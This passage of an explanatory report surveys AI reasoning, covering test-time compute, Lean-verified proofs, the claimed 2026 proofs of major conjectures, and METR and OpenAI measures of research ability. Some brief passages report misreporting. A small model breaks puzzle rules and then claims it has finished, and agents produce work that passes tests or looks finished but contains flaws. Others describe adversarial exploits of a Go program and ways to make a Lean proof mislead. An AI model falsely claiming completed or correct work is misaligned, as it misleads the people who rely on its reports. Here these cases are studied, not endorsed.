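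Newer models made better use of large budgets. They solved harder problems, and on every test except HealthBench they solved the problems within their reach more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving as the budget grew. Testing a newer model at only one small budget can therefore miss much of what it can do. Splitting the budget into several separate attempts worked best on questions that need no tools, and worst on tasks where the model has to build on changes it has already made to files or programs.

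### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they think in words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognise afterwards. In 2024, Liu, Griffiths and others tested language models on such tasks. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on some but not all of them. One task where it did required learning a hidden grammar from strings of letters.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one very simple task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, then given some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning, because it tended to return to the irrelevant numbers and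 try to use them. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy rose with more reasoning in the experiment that controlled the reasoning budget.

DeepSeek's R1 showed the largest drop, from 70% to 30% accuracy on questions containing five distractions, but longer reasoning may not have caused it. Gema and colleagues got this result by drawing five answers to each question and ranking them by length, and an answer may be long because the model was already confused. When they set the reasoning budget themselves, R1 did not show the same drop. Claude Opus 4 did get worse under a controlled budget, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

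These failures are fairly specific. Accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests stayed high with long reasoning, and the researchers had designed the other tasks to expose failures. On one of those tasks, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading details. Giving the models a few worked examples largely fixed this.

Models are also bad at judging how much thought a problem needs. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result, and was less accurate on the two-step task. A model that allocated its effort sensibly would reason for about as long on two combined tasks as on the two separately. None of the ten models tested did this. Training on examples with better-proportioned reasoning improved how models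 allocated effort and also raised accuracy, by about five points on average for a model with eight billion weights.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found something similar in models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made an untrained model much worse and gave erratic results after standard training. When the developers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, longer reasoning helped up to a point, and the best version needed only 35 to 40 tokens. At least some overthinking therefore comes from how developers train a model and may disappear with better training.

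### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A long chain of reasoning also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of a flawless solution is 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. If it corrects nine out of ten errors, the chances rise to 88%, 77% and 36%.

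*BeyondBench* (2025) records such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, began a seven-disk puzzle correctly but broke the rules on move 23 by putting a large disk on a smaller one. It generated another 40 moves, followed by a statement that it had finished.

Shojaee and colleagues tested much stronger models on this puzzle and three others, using a simulator to check every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed almost every time on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed at about eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the full procedure for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how far such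 models can reason.

The main reply was that the experiment had measured the models' capacity to write out long answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take perhaps 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, far more than the 64,000 that the original experiment allowed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers a related explanation for the shorter reasoning, that the model stops early because the answer won't fit.

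This reply works for 15 disks but not for eight. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens on the same assumption. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the experiment with up to eight disks, judged 30,000 tokens sufficient, and did not regard the token limit as the main constraint. The successful programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for 255 moves without running a program. The models failed even when they were given the procedure, which suggests that they could not.

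This weakness matters less for a comparison with people than the title of the Apple study implies. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, and the study had no human baseline. Letting the model run its own program removes the problem, since the computer executes the moves without error. Mistakes remain a problem in tasks that no program can do, such as a long legal argument.

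A constant chance of error at each move does not explain all the failures either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It did far worse on River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left together. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 moves, and the model usually went wrong after about four. Failures on some larger versions are not evidence, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the three-pair version can be solved. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains many worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi and few of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the model had less to learn from.

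## Problems whose answers can be checked: mathematics, programming and games

Machines have overtaken the best human players in chess and Go, where a program can check every move against the rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Go has too many possible moves for that approach, so DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Some of its successors learned entirely by playing against themselves. Because the rules determine who has won, such a program can play millions of practice games and get a correct result for each.

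A program can be far stronger than any human in ordinary play and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent played poorly by normal standards but won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo had probably met few such positions when it practised against itself.

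A model's blind spot matters most when an opponent is looking for it. In mathematics, a blind spot makes the model miss some proofs, but it can't get a false statement accepted as a theorem if the checker is sound.

Programming contests use a weaker checker, which runs each submitted program on a set of hidden test cases. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. A system from OpenAI solved all 12 under the same time limit. Its first submission was correct for 11 of them, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. Human teams may also resubmit, with a time penalty. Each team shared a single computer, though, so the people and the system had equal time but not equal resources.

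### What a Lean proof certifies

Wrong programs can pass their tests, as some did on HumanEval, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A mathematical proof has to cover every case, and a computer can check that it does if the proof is written in the programming language Lean.

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians later adopted it. A user writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives m + n as half their sum. The kernel then checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel checks a step the same way whether a person saw it at once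 or a language model found it after a thousand failed attempts.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists the usual ways authors can still mislead themselves or others. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", or add a false statement as an axiom. Readers can catch both with a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on. Wrong definitions are harder to spot. An author can attach the name TheRiemannHypothesis to some other statement, or redefine the whole numbers and prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. So an expert has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For several famous problems, the maintainers of Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, have already done this.

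A valid Lean proof also does not guarantee that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is right. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and wrote a proof that relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but this product equals −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it instead produced a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check did not reveal the error in the original.

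Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the prose can be ambiguous. This result concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether a machine can translate most ordinary papers well.

### First Proof and FrontierMath

Most mathematicians still write proofs in prose, and it takes experts to judge them. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that people have solved but not yet published, so that no system can look up the answer. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes a pilot round in February 2026 in which AI companies' internal systems did far better than the models they sold to the public. The project then restricted entry to publicly available models. It ran a second batch of ten problems in June and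 a third in October.

In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), five systems each got one attempt per problem, and about 30 referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each system had 24 hours and no human help (First Proof, 2026). Systems lost points for wrong answers, so submitting nothing could score better than submitting a doubtful solution.

| Batch | Best system, correct out of 10 | Its cost | OpenAI's model alone, correct out of 10 | Its cost |
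|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 6 to 7 | $3,200 | 4 to 5 | $117 |
| October 2026 | 9 | $1,888 | 7 | $36 |

ProofCouncil, a harness that uses several companies' models and was built by a team led by academics, was the best system both times. The June scores are ranges because some proofs had flaws on the border between minor and serious. OpenAI's October entry, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of ProofCouncil's base models. Astra alone cost about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil used more computation and produced two more correct solutions than Astra, at a cost of over $900 for each additional one.

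Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a system solves seven out of ten, the usual 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The batches also contained different problems, so part of the improvement since June may be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the wide gap to the fifth entrant. That system used Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. It cost about $2,000 in total, and all of its solutions contained major errors.

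Even the good solutions were often hard to read. The referees' average score for exposition was negative for a third of ProofCouncil's answers. They judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A journal that required clear writing and adequate citations would have sent back many of the correct proofs.

The human baseline is unusual because people had solved all ten problems before the test began. But these were specialists with no time limit, often working on questions from their own research, and no human group attempted the whole set under a 24-hour limit. Few mathematicians could do well in a day on problems that range from topology to statistics. The selection also helps the machines a little, because every problem had a known proof of at most 12 pages, whereas someone working on an open problem can't be sure that a short proof exists, or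 any proof at all.

Howlett's account of the June batch suggests one reason the systems succeeded. One system carried through a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The systems were also good at finding obscure results in the literature. In both cases, fatigue and limited reading time hold people back more than a lack of ideas does.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, with final answers that a program can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and later solved the only problem that no AI had solved. A correct final answer can come from a faulty derivation, so these results are weaker evidence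 of sound reasoning than First Proof's refereed proofs. Epoch had to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, even though experts had written them.

### From Navier–Stokes to Yang–Mills

A test with known answers can't show whether machines can solve problems that people have failed to solve. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem, and much bigger claims followed.

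On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point at which a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. OpenAI says that it can. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. An internal OpenAI model spent 88 hours on the problem, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

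OpenAI supplied a paper and a Lean proof that do not match. In one lemma of the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of a certain function requires m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues also found an inequality for which the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

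On 6 October, OpenAI made a still larger release, announcing solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given the same internal model. Other reported counts differ because people count different things. thezvi (2026) lists 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, and says that OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean proof. In most cases the model received a single prompt telling it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

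Each solution took computation equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models, not counting failed attempts. If each failed attempt took as long, the total was 3 × 4,000/372, or about 32 hours per solved problem, which is still very little for questions that specialists had worked on for decades.

One of the results concerns multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. For tables with n rows and n columns, the number of steps in the best known method grew roughly as n^2.37, and OpenAI's proof lowers the exponent to 2.25. When n is 10,000, n^2.37 is about three times n^2.25. These formulas leave out a constant factor that can be enormous, so the new method is not faster in practice, and the theorem only shows what is possible for very large n.

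Only about a third of the solved problems in the October results (127 of 372) came with Lean code, Hindustan Times reports. The evidence for the rest is in machine-written papers, often over 100 pages long, and specialists will probably need years to work through them all. The withdrawals confirm that some of the unformalised papers had problems, though three out of 722 is a small number so soon after the release.

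On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which grew out of a question about how little area a needle can sweep while turning around. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logical problems must be. OpenAI's third claim is that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is one part of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee also wants to be convinced that the proof is correct, and nobody outside can count it as a result until others can read it.

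### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About a quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8% of those up to a million. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. Its error grows roughly as x^θ, where θ is the largest real part of any zero of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to θ being 1/2, the lowest value possible. For x = 10¹², the error would then be on the order of a million, in a count of about 38 billion primes. OpenAI's October release had included two proofs of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that θ is less than 1.

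On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read that much code, so the result depended entirely on the checkers.

The formal statement was not Alpöge's own. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, and it was already part of Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it. In ordinary notation it reads

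if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2,

for every complex number s. The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians already knew about. The true zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement sets that point aside. Anyone who knows the subject can check these few conditions in minutes.

A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Number theorists had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted an exported copy of the proof. The exported copy can't run commands, so malicious code hidden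 in the original could not have altered the result.

Running several checkers guards against a proof that exploits a bug in one of them. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share errors, as with the language-model judges discussed earlier. But these are conventional programs written separately, and two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem. One of the checks took just over three minutes on Sutherland's computer. Alpöge and Claude had spent weeks finding the argument, and the quick check was possible only because they had written out every step.

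The argument itself is less clear. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has broken it into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. To take a simple case, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size, so proving that it is smaller proves that it is zero. In the proof, a similar tension between divisibility and size leads to the exponent 1/2.

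Very few people expected the result so soon. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had suggested about five weeks earlier that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. People have been poor at judging which open problems machines can't solve, and a problem's reputation for difficulty is weak evidence that it will remain unsolved.

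Official recognition will take longer, for reasons that don't cast doubt on the proof's logic. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete account for human readers, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the prize rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. The institute's president said that the rules predate AI.

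A rival proof became public on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford calls the argument credible and free of major gaps. Conrad supervised Masullo's doctorate, so he knows the work well but isn't a disinterested judge. Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission.

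Masullo had avoided AI, partly because he feared a model would use his ideas without crediting him. If his proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within human reach, and the machine's advantage was speed. Alpöge's timeline, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs about six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November. The comparison is loose, because Alpöge started with the October results and a long-standing interest in the problem.

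### Shortening the code

Within days, work on the proof became a large software engineering job. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as about 300,000 lines for the more readable one and 76,000 for the more compact one, less than half a percent of the original's length. Both prove the same theorems. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors.

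The kernel could check the final theorem after a deletion, and if the theorem still passed, the deleted lines were unnecessary. Rewriting 17 million lines of ordinary software in five days would be reckless, because programmers can seldom be sure that nobody needs what they delete. Few other programs have a complete formal statement of what they should do. A hospital's booking system, for example, has tests for some situations and many unwritten expectations about the rest, so an agent that shortened it as drastically could break something without failing a test. The rewriting shows what machines can do in programming when the checker is perfect, but they can probably do less elsewhere.

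Proof checkers also made it possible to build on the proof quickly. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider class of functions. The extension compiles, but Root.cz notes that it relies on three additional axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. The result remains conditional until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems.

### Understanding, selection and the human share

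Some mathematicians object that a proof nobody understands is not worth much. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published an open letter warning that companies that use open problems to test new models may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

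One reply is that people can come to understand the argument later. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and the shorter code is already a partial simplification. The second version of Rubinstein's account of the ideas, written with the help of several models, ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results. Two other expositions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI contributed heavily to both, and no person has fully reviewed either. The simplification so far depends on the same kind of machine writing that First Proof's referees often found hard to follow.

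The letter's complaint is about the purpose of the proofs, which no checker can settle, and not about whether machines can find them. Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and sits on OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, told Hindustan Times that a problem's real importance lies in the new avenues it opens. By that standard, it is too early to say how important the 2026 results are.

Selective reporting is a separate worry. OpenAI has not published a list of the roughly 3,600 problems that its model failed to solve in October, and it released the model's internal reasoning for only ten of the solved ones. This does not affect the individual theorems, because a correct proof stays correct no matter how many other attempts fail. But it hides which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve, which would be the most useful information for a comparison with people. A success rate of 9%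 on an unknown mixture of problems could mean that the model is strong in a few fields and very weak in others, or moderately good at everything.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. For decades, people had named it as the problem they would be most impressed to see a machine solve, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked an easy target afterwards. First Proof deals with selection more directly by fixing its ten problems before any system sees them.

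It is harder to settle how much of the credit belongs to people. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas he already knew from a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts Alpöge's repeated guidance with OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from one simple prompt. Even for those results, people chose the 4,000 problems, which earlier mathematicians had framed as precise questions with a definite answer.

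Anthropic has described an earlier, unsuccessful attempt in which Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It instead produced a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, wrote it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge's guidance could explain why the November attempt succeeded, but so could a better model or better starting material, since the November proof used an internal version of Claude and came after the October results. A fair test would give the same problem, without the expert, to a copy of the November model that had never seen the proof.

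Despite these objections, machines are still better than people at finding proofs that a machine can check, but how far this ability extends remains open. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, argues that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including improving AI systems. Understanding AI considers the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible because nobody has written a program that checks whether a wedding plan is good.

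## Judgement, research and other work that is slow to check

A judgement task is one whose result nobody can score quickly and automatically. Planning a wedding is an example, because the couple finds out whether the plan was good only on the day, when it is too late to try another, and even then the guests may disagree. Choosing a research direction is also a judgement task, and it matters more for comparing machine and human reasoning because AI companies hope to automate research.

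### Late, costly and disputed feedback

Feedback on a judgement task may come late, as when a chemist picks a topic and learns three years later whether it led anywhere. It may be expensive, since the only sure way to test a new method for training very large models may be to train one with it. Experts may also dispute the result, as philosophers do with each other's arguments, and more time or money does not settle such disputes.

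A task that is slow to check need not be long. An editor can choose between two opening paragraphs in a minute, and no program can confirm the choice. Finding a mathematical proof can take weeks, but once someone has written it in Lean, a computer may be able to check it within minutes. METR also distinguishes long tasks from large quantities of work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A test suite can still score the repaired system, so length and slow checking are separate difficulties, though research often has both.

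Forecasting tomorrow's weather is a borderline case of work that is slow to check. The feedback takes a day to arrive, but it is easy to get and nobody disputes it. Archives also hold decades of past weather, so a program can practise on those days without waiting. Research directions have no comparable archive, because nobody knows where the ones scientists rejected would have led.

### Why machines might lag

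Developers train reasoning models largely on problems that a checker can score, and few judgement tasks are of this kind. The usual argument is that if skill at scorable problems only partly carries over to judgement, machines will improve more slowly at judgement than at mathematics and programming. This is a claim about relative progress, so it does not imply that people are good at judgement. People also get little feedback on their judgement, since a scientist who chooses ten research directions in a career sees at most ten results, each partly due to luck.

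The claim about training is only partly true, because developers can also use grades from people or from other language models, though these are noisy and expensive. If each expert picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time, it takes a majority vote of about 65 independent experts to pick the better one 95% of the time. Running a test suite, by contrast, costs almost nothing. And if the experts all favour fluent writing, adding more of them doesn't correct that bias, and a model trained on their choices learns to write fluently.

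Judgement tasks by definition offer few scorable problems, but many contain parts that can be scored. Planning an experiment, for example, includes estimating its cost, and the planner can later compare the estimate with the bill. A model can therefore practise some of the work even if nobody can score the whole plan.

How much skill carries over has to be measured. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software faults on which agents earn credit if their repairs pass the tests. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests 80% of the time would produce an acceptable repair about 40% of the time. Maintainers also reject work by people, and an agent might do better after a reviewer's comments, so the whole shortfall isn't necessarily a failure of judgement.

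eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports a similar gap in science. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on problems in the style of science olympiads and 25% on open-ended research tasks. But the research tasks may simply have been harder, and the scores alone can't separate difficulty from openness.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether machine skill is uneven across METR's tasks. The author listed in advance which task features to test, and almost none had a significant effect in the expected direction. The one exception was a feature that seems to mark tasks that need only known approaches, and its effect was barely significant on one measure. The author still believes that machine skill is uneven and suspects that METR's tasks are too alike to show it, since a program can grade all of them. This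 is plausible, as Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for value judgements.

### Expert verdicts on machine research

METR's evaluation of November 2026 tested judgement more directly. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that matter for automating AI research and that no program can score. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which requires judging what is worth measuring and how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

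The designs have improved, however. METR rated those from models a year older "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Both results can hold if a design can be competent without being one that METR's staff would use. The staff are also demanding judges because they design evaluations for a living. A count of zero can also mislead when the sample is small. If METR had scored 20 designs and the true success rate was 14%, it would still have found no useful design about one time in twenty.

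No instrument measures how good a philosophical argument is, so people have to set the standard for grading. A model that departs from that standard loses marks whether it missed a flaw or found one that people overlooked. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues asked experts to judge entire projects. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

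This is some of the clearest evidence that competent engineering doesn't guarantee competent research. But it comes from only two projects, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have undervalued a different approach. A better test would give the same questions to a second human team and not tell the judges who wrote which paper. First Proof's referees graded mathematics without knowing which system had written it, and such precautions matter more when grading depends more on opinion.

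### OpenAI's "jagged frontier"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the everyday tasks that the company's own researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Some of this rise may come from which tasks researchers give the agents, a caveat from OpenAI reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if agents completed 60% of routine tasks and 10% of novel ones, an increase in the share of routine tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large in seven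 months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder tasks as they get better.

OpenAI calls the result a "jagged frontier" because success varies so much between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for three broad categories between August and October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, lists narrower categories.

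| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run trained models | 25% |

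Agents can do badly even at work that is easy to check. In the table, they did worst at coding, while communication is near the top. Yet code is easier to check, since a program that runs a trained model either gives the right output fast enough or it doesn't. One possible reason is that the coding tasks were longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's internal software. The rate for communication may also be too high, because a subtle mistake in a summary is easier to miss than a crash. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

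The table also leaves out the choice of what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes earlier data, from January to August, which OpenAI sorted into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. Researchers used agents more across these phases, but agents still rarely did high-level planning, perhaps because they plan badly or because researchers like to choose their own directions.

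OpenAI's interviews with its researchers give some support to the first explanation. The researchers said that agents still lack "research taste" and are worse than people at choosing promising directions. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind both models.

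These recollections come from people with a stake in the answer, so they may understate the machine's share. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last long.

### Naam's critique of time horizons

OpenAI's figures are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. He has already adjusted this figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The corresponding figure at Google is about nine minutes.

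Naam compares these figures with estimates based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which implies that horizons grow about sevenfold each year. The resulting estimates are 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted.

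The published success rates allow a rough check. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the middle of OpenAI's two ranges, METR's curve through the two rates for each month gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of two to eight hours, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. But the same data can support a claim of either rapid or slow progress, because agents became much better at long tasks and apparently kept failing at many short ones.

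One reply to Naam is that the two kinds of horizon are based on different people. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the company's code. If the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers applied here, it would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that METR expected such a difference, of up to tenfold, but answers that the gap is larger. The rest of the gap may come from messier tasks and stricter standards of success. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

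Another reply is that an agent that fails on its own may still save a researcher hours, so unaided success is a poor measure of usefulness. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep their coding agents. These answers are hypothetical, and people can be more enthusiastic than their results justify. Still, Naam's critique is stronger as a warning against treating horizons as the length of work AI can do unaided than as evidence that AI adds little to research.

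### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

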